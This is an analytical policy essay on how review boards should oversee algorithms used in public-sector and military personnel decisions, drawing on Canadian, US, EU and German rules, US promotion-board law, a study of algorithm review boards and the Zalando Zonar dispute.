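Peer review becomes compulsory at level 2. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department must publish the complete review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. Public servants, unions and journalists can therefore read the findings while there is still time to object. This is a large advantage over the Army's procedure, in which the reports go into a catalogue for authorised users within the Defense Department.

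The department responsible for the system consults the experts. The weakness of the peer review clause is that it requires the department to publish their findings but not to act on them. Under that clause alone, a department could publish a damning review and launch the system the next day. Few officials would want to defend that decision, so publication puts some pressure on them. But the pressure depends on someone outside the department reading and understanding the review, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have alarmed that reader.

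Peer review also tends to happen once, before launch. A reviewer who sees only the design cannot know, for instance, how raters in one branch will word their evaluations the following year. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule.

### The US federal memo on AI

US agencies work under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises it as an attempt to speed up the use of AI while managing the risks of high-impact applications. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI used to determine the terms or conditions of employment is high-impact.

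An agency has to follow minimum practices for such systems. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does Not What It Says* lists testing and a written impact assessment before deployment, and monitoring and operator training afterwards. The agency must also provide human oversight and offer affected people a remedy or appeal, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. It must pause or stop using any system that does not comply. Officials can waive the practices, but the agency then has to report the waiver publicly and justify it.

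A copy of OMB's wording published by the ACLU (2025), which may be a draft, also calls for an independent review process before an agency accepts the risk of a high-impact use. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* reports that M-25-21 gave large agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. Such a board coordinates AI across a whole agency. It could send a promotion score to specialists but is unlikely to rerun the model itself.

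An agency does not have to follow the minimum practices if it can show that its model is not a "principal basis" for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, interpreted that phrase in a memorandum that MeriTalk dates to August 27. According to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, because the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

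OPM means a review of one applicant's case, which is different from a review of the model. An official may read a file carefully, agree with the score and still not know that the model is wrong about a quarter of another branch.

The test is easier to meet for some models than for others. A promotion board that reads each complete file and also sees a score could plausibly pass it, but a screening model probably could not. If the software removes 1,500 of 2,000 applicants and an official reads only the remaining 500 files, nobody has reviewed the data on the people it removed, and the score was the entire basis for the decision about them. Reading the 500 files carefully would not make up for the missing review of the other 1,500.

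OPM's guidance concerns federal hiring, but M-25-21 may cover more military systems. The memo excludes national security systems, which include systems critical to military missions. By law, that mission-critical category does not include routine personnel-management applications, so an unclassified promotion score probably falls under the memo.

### The EU's reliance on the provider

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or evaluating workers as high-risk, but it does not require an outside body to approve these systems before an employer uses them. The Act relies instead on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

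The provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the AI system complies. For some biometric systems, the Act can require an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. An employer that builds its own promotion model is both provider and user, so its position is much like that of the Army's application sponsor.

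The Act gives outsiders some power later. National authorities can demand the documentation and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. These rules make it riskier for a provider to sign a careless declaration, but a regulator may not investigate without a complaint, and people who don't know that a model misjudged them are unlikely to complain.

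These duties will not apply to employment systems until December 2, 2027. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026. Armed forces may never have to comply, because the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Four models, sorted by consequence

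The IDA rule, which goes by a model's effect on individual careers, gives sensible answers for the clearest cases.

Peer review and verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) are not enough for a promotion score, which also needs a review board. An error affects a particular officer, who may not find out and may not get another chance. There is no agreed standard to validate the score against, and the office that would accredit it gains from using it. Peer review and VV&A would still be useful as evidence for the board.

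Verification, validation and accreditation should be enough for a forecast of how many training places are needed. Planners learn within months how many people left each specialty, so they can compare the prediction with what happened. They also have to deal with the empty classrooms if they accredit a bad model. The Air Force's *Verification, Validation and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2020) already requires this procedure for models the service owns or manages.

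Gelder and colleagues set a reasonable standard for this case. Planners should be able to trace a new forecast from data to output at least as well as they could trace the old one, and a central forecast should perform at least as well as the separate forecasts it replaces. In their fictional example, some of the people involved doubt the model, perhaps because nobody has explained to them in detail how it reaches its predictions. A peer review that the planners could read might help.

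The rule is less helpful with job matching, because the consequences depend on the job seeker's circumstances. Peer review is probably enough for the Navy's job suggestions, which sailors can ignore, as long as the reviewers compare the suggestions shown to similar sailors. For Army civilians whose posts are excess, much the same software comes close to determining who keeps a job, so it needs a review board.

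A staffing forecast that managers later use to choose layoffs is the hardest case. For example, a model that predicts how many of its 400 logistics clerks an agency will need next year might give a number that is 20 too low. If planners use the forecast to budget for training, they provide too few places and fix the problem the year after. But if managers use it to plan cuts, the same code, data and error cause 20 people to lose jobs that the agency needed them to do.

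Under the IDA rule, this model would rightly have gone to peer review or VV&A when the developer finished it. But a model's sensitivity depends on its use, so using this one for layoffs requires a new and stricter review. Someone has to notice the change, however, and the managers planning the cuts may see no reason to mention it.

Existing rules handle a change of use unevenly. The Army regulation requires a new accreditation for a different use, but the sponsor who wants that use also grants the accreditation. Canada's scope guide calls for an updated impact assessment when a system is significantly modified, and nobody has modified this one. Its new role in decisions about individual employees should bring it under the directive, if officials recognise that the role has changed. The EU rule is the most direct, because an employer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk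 takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

A better rule would classify decisions rather than models. The Army's problem statement already lists the decisions that a model will inform. An organisation could treat that list as a limit and require someone outside the sponsor's office to approve any addition. The clerks' forecast would then be approved only for training budgets, and managers would need that outside approval to use it for layoffs.

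Canada's test of reversibility is also worth adding to the IDA rule, because some aggregate forecasts do lasting harm without naming anyone. If a service closes a specialty's training pipeline because of a bad forecast, rebuilding it could take years, and everyone in the specialty will have fewer posts to rise into. A forecast with that much influence should have reviewers from outside the planning office.

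### Which questions can technical reviewers answer?

Technical reviewers can establish whether the code follows its formula, how often the model is wrong and for which groups, whether its scores change after retraining, and whether it predicts better than the method it would replace. Two competent teams with the same data and the same definition of an error should reach similar answers, and if they don't, they can usually find out why.

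Even perfect testing would leave some questions open. Gelder and colleagues point out that a gap between two groups' predictions is almost inevitable unless the developer designs the model to remove it, and that a gap alone does not prove a legal or ethical violation. A statistician can measure the gap, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowledge of the law, the job, and how the gap compares with the results of the old procedure. Testing also cannot settle whether a service may show a forecast to a promotion board at all, or how many officers it may wrongly exclude to save several weeks of reading.

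Even in a purely technical review, someone answers these questions, often without much discussion, by picking the referent, the groups to test and the pass mark. The planners who will use a training forecast can reasonably make those choices, but the choices for a promotion score should belong to people who do not benefit from having fewer files to review.

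## Should the board be ad hoc or standing?

The choice between an ad hoc board, which dissolves after one case, and a standing board matters most after the first review, because few personnel models stay unchanged. Gelder and colleagues warn that a model trained on old records may predict less well as policies, culture and the economy change, so its owners have to keep updating it.

### The case for each form

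An ad hoc board can have members chosen for the model it reviews. Reviewing a score based on the text of officers' evaluations requires someone who knows how raters write, while reviewing a forecast of how many clerks an agency will need requires someone who knows workforce planning. A standing board would have to keep both experts as members or judge some models without the right one.

The members of an ad hoc board also have less time to grow close to the model's users. A standing board deals with the same personnel command year after year. Its members hear about the command's deadlines, get to know the developers and may not want to spoil a good working relationship. They have their earlier approvals to defend. An ad hoc board that meets for six weeks avoids most of these problems, although in a small service its members may have known the users for 20 years before the first meeting.

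The main weakness of an ad hoc board is that someone has to convene it. If the sponsor does, its officials choose the members, the question and the date. They can also decide that next year's version of the algorithm is close enough to the old one to need no review, and the board will have disbanded by then, so it can't object.

A standing board can start a review without being asked. It can also keep track of which faults the developer promised to fix and hold different models to the same standard. Two ad hoc boards might reach opposite decisions on the same gap in error rates between branches without either knowing about the other. A standing board also gives employees somewhere to send complaints when no review is under way. But the organisation has to staff and fund it every year, even when there is little to review.

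Some institutions leave the choice open. In Germany, for example, an employer and its works council can form a conciliation committee for one dispute or keep a permanent one.

### How US law sets up an officer promotion board

Promotion boards for US military officers are a well-developed example of ad hoc bodies in personnel decisions. The service secretaries convene them as needed, according to RAND's *Promotion Boards*. The boards judge people rather than models, but their rules address many of the same concerns.

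The main rules for active-duty officers are in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The statute gives reasons for few of them, but the dangers they address are fairly easy to infer. Many of the rules would also suit a board that reviews models.

| Rule for promotion boards | Likely danger | Counterpart for a model review board |
|---|---|---|
| The service secretary appoints at least five officers, all senior to the candidates | Officers judging their own rivals | Reviewers who do not compete with the people the model scores |
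| At least one member comes from each competitive category (a group of officers who compete with one another for promotion), if a suitable officer is available | Ignorance of what a good career looks like in that category | Someone who knows each kind of career the model scores |
| Members swear to act "without prejudice or partiality", with regard to officers' fitness and the service's efficiency | Favouritism, or loyalty to one's own branch | A written undertaking to consider both the people scored and the organisation |
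| Nobody serves on two successive boards for the same category and grade | One group's tastes deciding a career twice | New reviewers when a rejected model returns |
| The service gives at least 30 days' notice, and candidates may write to the board | A decision based on an incomplete record | Notice of the review to the people scored, with time to comment |
| A majority must recommend each officer | One forceful member deciding the result | A recorded vote |
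| Superiors may not reprimand or coerce members over their recommendations | Pressure from above | The same protection |
| Every member signs the report, which certifies that the board carefully considered each record | Members approving files that nobody read | A signed statement of which tests the reviewers ran and read |

The rule on successive boards is narrower for the reserve forces. According to FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 14102*, it applies only if the second board will consider an officer whom the first passed over. The Coast Guard Reserve has a similar condition, according to the text on GovInfo, and also limits each board to one year. The reserve wording suggests that the rule is meant to give an officer passed over by one group of senior officers a hearing from another.

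A developer whose model a board has rejected could reasonably ask for new members to review it. The greater danger for the people a model scores is that a board that approved it last year will be reluctant to find that the approval was a mistake. New members would reduce that danger too, but they would know less about the model.

Promotion boards can work without the memory of earlier boards because each officer arrives with a full record, which a new board is meant to read afresh. A model's history is harder to hand over. Reviewers need to know which branch the model made errors on last year, what the developer changed and whether the change worked. Gelder and colleagues describe how promotion board members may calibrate their standards by practising on a handful of files from an earlier year, whose outcomes the service already knows. A new review board could similarly begin by repeating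 last year's tests on last year's model and checking that it gets the same results.

The law also ensures that promotion boards meet. Unless another law provides an exception, the U.S. Code forbids a service to promote an active-duty officer whom no board has recommended, so a personnel office generally can't skip the board and still promote officers. An ad hoc review board would need similar backing, such as a rule that no promotion board may see a model's scores until reviewers have reported on that version of the model.

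The Army boards that choose new generals take up a lot of senior officers' time. In The Bulwark's *Playing Politics with Military Promotions*, a retired general writes that each board normally has 18 senior officers who spend 10 to 14 days on the files, or 180 to 252 days of work in total. Members score every file alone and in confidence before they discuss the candidates near the cutoff. Model reviewers could adopt this independent scoring with little effort by writing down their own conclusions before they hear anyone else's.

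The general's main complaint is about what happens after a board finishes. He cites a New York Times report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed nine Navy officers from a list that a board of admirals had chosen. The secretary has the authority to review the lists, and the ban on coercing board members does not take that authority away. A board that has dissolved also cannot easily defend its recommendations. If an ad hoc board recommended against a model and the sponsor used it anyway, the reviewers would already be back in their ordinary jobs.

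### Eight boards that review algorithms

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) provides some evidence on how these boards work in practice. The researchers contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them about how their organisations oversee it. The interviews took place between July and September 2023 and lasted 30 minutes to an hour each. Eight interviewees worked in industry, three in government, three in universities and three in nonprofits.

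Eight of the 17 reported a board that reviews algorithms. The boards differed in almost every respect:

| Sector | Members | How they join | What they review | When they meet | Power to decide | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | Volunteer | Depends on risk | Quarterly | None | None given |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Volunteer | Documentation | Around releases | None | Not yet decided |
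| Health | One-third from leadership, such as managers or lead data scientists | Volunteer | Everything | Around releases | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before launch |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Volunteer | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader; others as needed | Part of the job | Everything | Monthly and around releases, with some work done separately | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
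| Health | Clinicians | Volunteer | Models in development, on request | Members work separately | None | None given |
| Finance | Model risk officers; data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, with effort matched to risk | Members work separately | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Model risk officers; data scientists as needed | Part of the job | Everything, with effort matched to risk | Members work separately | Consensus | No public failures |

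All eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied look like standing bodies, although the study does not classify them as ad hoc or standing. Two meet only when a release is due, but they continue to exist between releases. The study therefore cannot show whether standing boards do better than ad hoc ones.

Interviewees described ways to keep a standing board from becoming a bottleneck. Those from two organisations with boards of 12 or more people said that groups of three or four members handle individual reviews. Another board stopped requiring every developer to present a report in person because the meetings were too hard to arrange. One finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals can be almost instant, while complex ones take two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approval of a tool that will work with electronic health records can take more than a year, with several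 checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

Relying on volunteers is risky for personnel work. Two interviewees said that more people volunteered than their boards needed, but another had trouble getting timely work from members whose main jobs came first. Promotion boards meet on fixed dates, so a review that arrives two weeks late may be useless. Serving on the review board should probably be part of its members' official duties.

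Half the boards had no settled measure of success, and no interviewee could name a threshold for it. Several of the measures in use would make a bad board look good. The number of approvals goes up if reviewers approve everything. A lack of public failures is even weaker evidence of success for promotions than for banking, because an officer whom a model wrongly excludes may never find out. Counting the problems that reviewers catch is better, but a low count could mean good models or poor reviewers.

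Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards appeared to be the most actively used and impactful of the approaches they examined, but the evidence is thin. Of the 17 interviewees' organisations, 13 had written policies on responsible AI and only eight had boards. Nobody could define success, so the claim about impact rests on the interviewees' opinions. Those opinions were favourable, and seven of the nine people without a board thought one would be promising. But the researchers found some of their interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where people probably favour oversight more than typical personnel staff do.

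The researchers acknowledge that they chose a deliberately narrow sample and that technical staff may not see everything their employers do. They relied on what people told them and did not record employers' names, so nobody else can check the accounts. They don't say that any of the boards reviews hiring or promotion models. Most of the boards are in health and finance, which already had regulators and strict risk controls. Ten interviewees said a board must fit with existing oversight to succeed, and personnel offices may have much less oversight to build on.

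Seven interviewees called ongoing monitoring a challenge. Monitoring is one of the main reasons to have a standing board, but the board will not do it unless someone has the time and the data.

### One year with a promotion model

Suppose a service retrains a promotion-scoring model every autumn, finishes on November 30 and gives the scores to a promotion board that convenes on July 1. By law, the service must announce the board by June 1, and candidates' letters must arrive by June 21. The reviewers have 26 weeks to decide which version of the model the board will use if they want to finish before the announcement.

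| Time of year | What happens | Ad hoc board | Standing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November | The developer retrains the model | Does not exist yet | Tells the developer which of last year's faults to fix and which tests to expect |
| December to May | Reviewers test the new version | Forms, learns the model, tests it, reports and dissolves | Compares the new version with the old one on the same files |
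| June | The service announces the promotion board, and candidates write to it | Has dissolved | Checks that nobody changes the approved version |
| July | The promotion board uses the scores | Has dissolved | Receives reports of technical faults |
| August and September | The service learns who was selected | Has dissolved | Compares scores with results and plans next year's tests |

A review of the length the finance interviewee described would fit easily into the 26 weeks before the announcement. The year-long health process would not, because the service would replace the model before the reviewers finished. Three seven-week checkpoints would take 21 weeks and fit, but four would take 28 and miss the announcement. An ad hoc board would also start later than a standing one, because the service must first appoint its members and give them access to personnel records. If that takes ten weeks,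 only 16 remain for the review.

Some of the best evidence comes in August and September, after a conventional ad hoc board has disbanded. One solution is to appoint the board for a year, from October to the following September. Its members would follow one version of the algorithm from training to results, and the service could still replace them before they had spent much time with its users. This term would also fit within the Coast Guard Reserve's one-year limit for promotion boards.

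A one-year board could still miss a slow change. If the model wrongly excluded 3% of one branch's officers in its first year, 5% in the second, 7% in the third and 9% in the fourth, four separate boards could each approve it under a 10% limit. Members who had served all four years would be more likely to ask why the figure had tripled.

A new board could see the same trend from good records. Gelder and colleagues recommend storing the exact data, code and settings behind each version, which would let a new board rerun all four. They also want tools for outside reviewers prepared in advance so that an investigation can start promptly. These measures would remove much of the standing board's advantage if someone other than the developer keeps the archive and the new members have time to use it.

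Some problems may appear only after the first year. AutoCSL, the Army's algorithm for inviting officers to command assessment, was trained to match human readers' judgments and then replaced the boards of such readers. Unless people keep scoring a sample of files by hand, later versions will have fewer recent human judgments to learn from. If the Army trained them on who later received a command, they would be learning partly from the algorithm's earlier choices. Reviewers of the first version would have had little reason to test for this, but later reviewers would need to know how the training data had changed.

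Neither an ad hoc nor a standing review board could watch a promotion board at work, because the U.S. Code keeps the proceedings secret from anyone who is not a member, except as needed to process the board's report. With permission, reviewers could compare the model's scores with the list of officers selected, but they would not learn whether members had used the scores or ignored them. To test whether the scores influence decisions, reviewers could ask two practice panels to judge the same old files, one with the scores and one without. A standing board could repeat this experiment every few years to see whether people were coming to rely on the model more.

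### The Air Force's proposed workforce council

The RAND report *A Selection of Implementable Actions to Establish an Air Force Workforce Analytics Center of Excellence* (White, Hall and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standing council for major Air Force workforce decisions. The Workforce Evaluation and Review Council would have three chairs: the deputy chief of staff for personnel, the deputy chief of staff for operations and the commander of Air Education and Training Command. A reorganised Air Force Manpower Analysis Agency would run the process and provide analysis and continuity.

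The council would govern workforce decisions, not the models behind them. It would be a poor substitute for a review board because its chairs would use the forecasts. The agency that briefed them also develops CASTLE, the Air Force's AI staffing forecast, and expects it to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than traditional analysis, according to Joint Base San Antonio. White and colleagues want a chief risk officer to lead the analysis of risks to the mission and the force, but that officer would work inside the same agency.

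The council could still help a review board by noticing when managers put a model to a new use, such as using a training forecast to cut posts. If such cuts had to go through the council, its staff would see which forecast the managers were relying on. The Air Force could then require approval from reviewers outside the agency before the council acted on a forecast in a new way. In a civilian department, an agency-wide AI governance board could do the council's job.

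### A small standing core with added members

A mixed board has a few permanent members and adds others for each case. Three of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe work roughly this way. One health board has three fixed roles and brings in people such as a health equity expert when it needs them. The two finance boards call on data scientists in addition to their risk officers.

The same three boards make membership part of the job, review every model and can refuse one. Of the five volunteer boards, only two can refuse a model and only one reviews every model. Three boards are far too few to show that the mixed form caused any of this, and strict regulation of banks and hospitals may explain the whole pattern. But they suggest that a board can add members case by case and still review every model.

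For personnel models, the core would keep the archive and a list of approved models and uses. It would run a fixed set of tests on each retrained version and compare the scores with the results every year. It would bring in the added members when a model is new, when someone wants to use it for a different decision, or when a version fails a test. The core must be able to bring them in without the sponsor's permission, or the mixed form will have the main weakness of an ad hoc board.

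An organisation with 12 models, all retrained yearly, would have to fill 60 seats a year if it gave each model its own board of five. If it instead had a core of three members and added four more for each model that needed a full review, it would fill 15 seats in a year with three full reviews.

The three core members would still serve long enough to grow close to the users, and they would control much of what the four added members learned. The added members can outvote the core, but they may not want to if everything they know about the model comes from it. They should therefore have direct access to the archive and write their first assessments before hearing the core's opinion. Fixed, staggered terms would limit how long each core member stayed without replacing the whole core at once.

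An organisation could go further and deny the core a vote, giving it a role much like that of the administrative staff who serve a promotion board. This would keep people who had become friendly with the users from influencing the decision by voting, but it would also deny a vote to those who knew the model best. It seems better to let the core approve routine versions that pass every test, and to require a majority of the added members to approve anything else. A developer might then present a major change as routine, so the tests and the definition of a new version have to be in writing before the retraining starts.

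The mixed form suits a service that retrains several promotion and assignment models every year. An agency that plans to use a model for only one round of layoffs has little need for a permanent core. An ad hoc board would do, as long as a rule prevents the layoffs from starting without its report and the board continues until the agency has seen the results. For an employer with one promotion model, a new board each year with a good archive may be enough.

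Small employers may struggle to staff any of these boards. The only person in Hadley and colleagues' study who rejected the idea of a review board cited the organisation's small size. Several small employers could share a core of members, particularly if they bought the same model from the same vendor, and each could add someone who knew its own jobs.

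## Who should sit on the board?

Gelder and colleagues want three experts on a review board, one each in machine learning, law and the personnel process. A hypothetical example shows what each would add. Suppose a service trains software on ten years of captains' files and promotion boards' decisions on them. The software scores each captain from 0 to 100, and the board choosing new majors sees the score beside the file. The developer reports that, in old cases, 95% of the captains whom boards had selected received high scores.

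### What each specialist would notice

The machine-learning specialist would ask how the developer got the 95%. Perhaps the archive holds each captain's whole career, including evaluations written after the promotion board met. Some of those evaluations include congratulations on being selected, so the model's accuracy comes partly from records of the decision it is supposed to predict. The figure might fall to 70% on this year's files, which can't contain the board's decision. A lawyer or a personnel officer would probably miss this, because every document in the archive is genuine.

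Suppose the developer removes the late evaluations, finds that women score lower on average, and offers to add points to their scores to close the gap. This would be easy to program, but Gelder and colleagues warn that such corrections may be legal in personnel management only in limited circumstances. The lawyer would know that treating candidates differently because of their sex can itself be discrimination, even when the aim is more equal results.

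The personnel specialist would know why past boards chose as they did. Boards promote partly according to how many officers the service needs, so their standards shift from year to year. If the service was short of logisticians in three of the ten years, boards may have promoted 80% of them in those years instead of the usual 60%. The model would learn to score phrases common in logistics files higher, and would keep doing so after the shortage ended. The machine-learning specialist would see a pattern that predicts past decisions well and the lawyer would see nothing unlawful, but someone who had sat on those boards might remember the shortage.

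### Who is missing from the list?

Statisticians who specialise in personnel testing study whether tests predict job performance. They would spot a problem with this model that the other specialists might miss. The service can only observe how captains perform as majors if it promotes them. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.40 with later performance across all captains. If the service promoted the 30% with the highest scores and tracked only them, the correlation would be about 0.22, because their scores vary less.

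A board that didn't know this might reject a fairly good model. A standard correction exists, but it assumes that promotion depended only on the score, and promotion boards consider much else. A developer could therefore use the correction to make a poor model look good, but a testing statistician would know when to distrust the correction.

The people whom the model scores are also missing from the boards. None of the eight that Hadley and colleagues described listed a seat for them. Gelder and colleagues want developers to consult the groups that a model will affect and, once the new process is running, to ask people whether it seems fair. This is useful, but the developer chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

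A serving captain might know about problems that a retired member of a promotion board might not. For example, raters in secret units keep their evaluations vague, which the model could treat as faint praise. Captains would also be among the first to hear if raters started using words they thought the software would score highly.

Finally, the list has no outsider. Everyone inside the service may take for granted that a promotion board has three weeks and so needs a score to get through the files. An outsider is more likely to ask why the board can't have a fourth week, though there may be a good reason.

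### The rules for research ethics boards

US rules for research ethics boards reserve seats for people with different backgrounds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members, including at least one mainly concerned with science and at least one mainly concerned with nonscientific matters. At least one member must have no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who does. A member with a conflicting interest may give the board information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board may invite specialists, who do not vote.

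The Defense Department's version of the rules, *IRB membership* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), also requires at least five members. Universities, hospitals and government agencies have staffed such boards for decades, so a large employer could probably do so too, although this doesn't show that the boards make good decisions.

The rules also allow one person to be both the non-scientist and the outsider, which would leave four insiders on a five-member board. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires more than half the members to be present at a full meeting, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present to approve the research. Three members could therefore meet without the outsider and approve a study by two votes to one, as long as one of the three was a non-scientist. A board for personnel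 models should require the outsider to be present.

The procedure for minor changes to approved research is worth copying. The chair or an experienced member can approve such a change alone, but only the full board can reject one. With the same rule for a promotion model, one reviewer could approve a routine update quickly but could not block it.

A model used for ordinary promotions usually falls outside the remit of an existing research ethics board, because such promotions are not research. The rules also exclude operational activities in support of defence, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify for this exclusion.

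Even if a research ethics board took the case, under the rules it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Those effects are the main reason to review a promotion score. The board could ask whether a trial would harm the captains who took part, but not whether promotion boards should rely on the score for the next 20 years.

### Germany's works councils

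Germany gives employees more than a seat on a board by letting staff in private companies elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. Regular elections take place every four years, and A&O Shearman's *Works council elections in Germany in spring 2026* (2025) gives the dates of the latest round as March 1 to May 31, 2026.

The council's power depends on what the employer wants to do. These are the main rights that bear on personnel models, from the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Works Constitution Act:

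| What the employer plans | What the works council can do | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance | Withhold its agreement | A conciliation committee decides |
| General criteria for assessing employees | Withhold its approval | A conciliation committee decides |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss | Withhold its approval | A conciliation committee decides |
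| One person's hiring, transfer or regrading, in companies with more than 20 employees | Refuse consent on grounds listed in the Act, such as a breach of the guidelines | The employer can go to the labour court |
| Staffing plans | Receive information, discuss the plans and make recommendations | The employer decides |

A promotion score could fall under any of the first three rows. According to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, monitoring technology includes software, and the employer can introduce such technology only if the council agrees or the committee decides the matter. The rule on selection guidelines still applies if the employer uses AI to draft them.

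A staffing forecast gets much weaker scrutiny, as in the IDA proposal. But if managers want to turn the forecast into rules for choosing whom to dismiss, the council must approve those rules. The Act therefore deals fairly well with forecasts that are put to a new use, because the council's rights depend on the decision rather than the software.

Works council members are not usually experts in machine learning. AlgorithmWatch (2020), an organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued that employers fail in their duty to inform the council if they can't explain how a system works, and that employees must also learn enough to understand these systems. Under the Act, a council can normally call on an outside expert only if its work requires one. Since 2021, an expert has automatically counted as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The council must still agree the details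 with the employer, and its members must understand the advice well enough to act on it.

The conciliation committee has an equal number of members from each side and an impartial chair. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. With three members on each side, a dispute over a promotion score could split the committee 3–3 and leave the chair to decide. The employer pays the committee's costs.

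No member of the committee is required to know statistics, so it could reach a fair compromise between the employer and the staff about a model that doesn't work. This form of committee is better suited to deciding how large an error rate is acceptable, once someone else has measured the errors.

The German system would not transfer directly to the US armed forces. The Act doesn't cover military personnel even in Germany, and US law bars service members from joining a union that would bargain over their conditions of service. A US service could still let captains elect one member of a review board. Because a captain who voted against a general's favourite project would need protection, the service could also adopt the German rule that employers may not penalise or favour council members, including in their careers, because of their role.

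### The dispute over Zalando's ratings

Employees at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer in Berlin, used software called Zonar to rate their colleagues. According to a study summarised in Böckler Impuls (2019), the magazine of the Hans Böckler Foundation, Zonar turned these ratings into individual scores and sorted employees into low, good and top performers. Zalando used the results as a basis for promotions and pay rises. The regular assessments took about one to three hours for each person.

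A German foundation claimed that Zonar, Zalando's system for ranking staff, had damaged the working environment without necessarily improving performance. Zalando rejected accusations that the tool increased stress and infringed privacy, according to Reuters' *Zalando defends system of ranking staff like online products* (2019). Neither side was neutral, since the foundation is close to Germany's trade union federation and Zalando was defending its own tool.

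Zalando's *Our Statement on the Hans Böckler Foundation Study* (2019) pointed out that the researchers had interviewed only ten of the 5,000 employees eligible to take part in Zonar. Ten interviews can't show how many employees were unhappy, but employees can describe how a ranking works without being a representative sample.

The study and the press coverage led Berlin's data protection authority to investigate. Its final note, *Abschlussvermerk zu „ZONAR“, dem 360-Grad Feedbacktool von Zalando* (BlnBDI, 2020), is dated about 13 months after the study came out. *Zalando and trade unions*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Zalando originally kept the feedback indefinitely and did not let employees see what colleagues wrote about them. After the authority stepped in, the company limited how long it kept feedback and let employees read the feedback about them. It also cut the maximum number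 of colleagues rating each person from eight to three.

The last change may have protected employees' privacy while making their scores less reliable. If each rater's errors are independent, the average of three ratings has about 63% more random error than the average of eight. A testing statistician would probably have raised this, and an employee representative could have said whether employees thought the trade was worth it.

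For a long time, Zalando's parent company had only a works council under European law, which lacked the powers of a German one. Turnout in its election was 25%, according to *Zalando and trade unions*. A German works council could have demanded changes before Zonar started, but the changes came after outside researchers interviewed employees and published what they said.

### Should the people scored have a vote?

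Employees know things that a review board needs to know, but they could share that knowledge as witnesses, so there has to be another reason to give them a vote.

One reason is trust. Gelder and colleagues warn that if enough people distrust an algorithm, the damage could outweigh its benefits. A captain passed over for promotion may find the result easier to accept if someone the captains elected has tested the model and could vote against it. A witness whom the review board ignored would reassure the captain much less.

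Another reason to include captains is balance. The personnel specialist may come from the office that wants a faster process. If the board excludes captains because they have a stake but keeps that specialist, it will hear mostly from one side.

The objections are also serious. The number of promotions is limited, so a change that raises some captains' scores pushes others down the list. A captain in military intelligence may, in good faith, notice every unfairness to intelligence officers but overlook those that hurt the infantry, so no single captain can represent both groups well.

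A member with access to the code would also learn which words raise a score, which would be valuable to any captain whose rater was about to write an evaluation. The German Act forbids works council members from disclosing or using business secrets, but a similar rule for captains would be hard to enforce. It might be enough to let the elected member see the test results and ask for new tests while only the technical members handle the code.

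The IDA advice to exclude or limit people with a significant vested interest might, if read strictly, keep every captain off the board. Majors have less to gain, but they succeeded under the old system and may favor it too much.

On balance, the captains should have a vote, as long as they can't decide the result alone. A board could include one elected captain and one more senior officer, since their different positions would partly offset each other. The captain may still need to withdraw from some decisions. None of this evidence shows that boards with employee members make better decisions, so the argument for including them is mainly about fairness and the knowledge they bring.

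### Appointment, removal, size and pay

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider these questions for companies that build advanced AI. They reason from a handful of well-known boards and do not measure which designs work best. With a few changes, most of their suggestions would make sense for personnel models.

Google shut down an AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments matter most, and suggest that a committee with enough time and expertise should make them. They also suggest that the board would be more independent if it chose the first members' successors itself. But a board that picks its own members may choose people who think alike, so the captains should elect their own representative every time.

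Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Schuett and colleagues would not allow a member to be removed for how they decided a case. In the armed forces, a commander could get around this rule by posting a troublesome member to another base, so a service would have to protect members from reassignment during their terms, except in an emergency.

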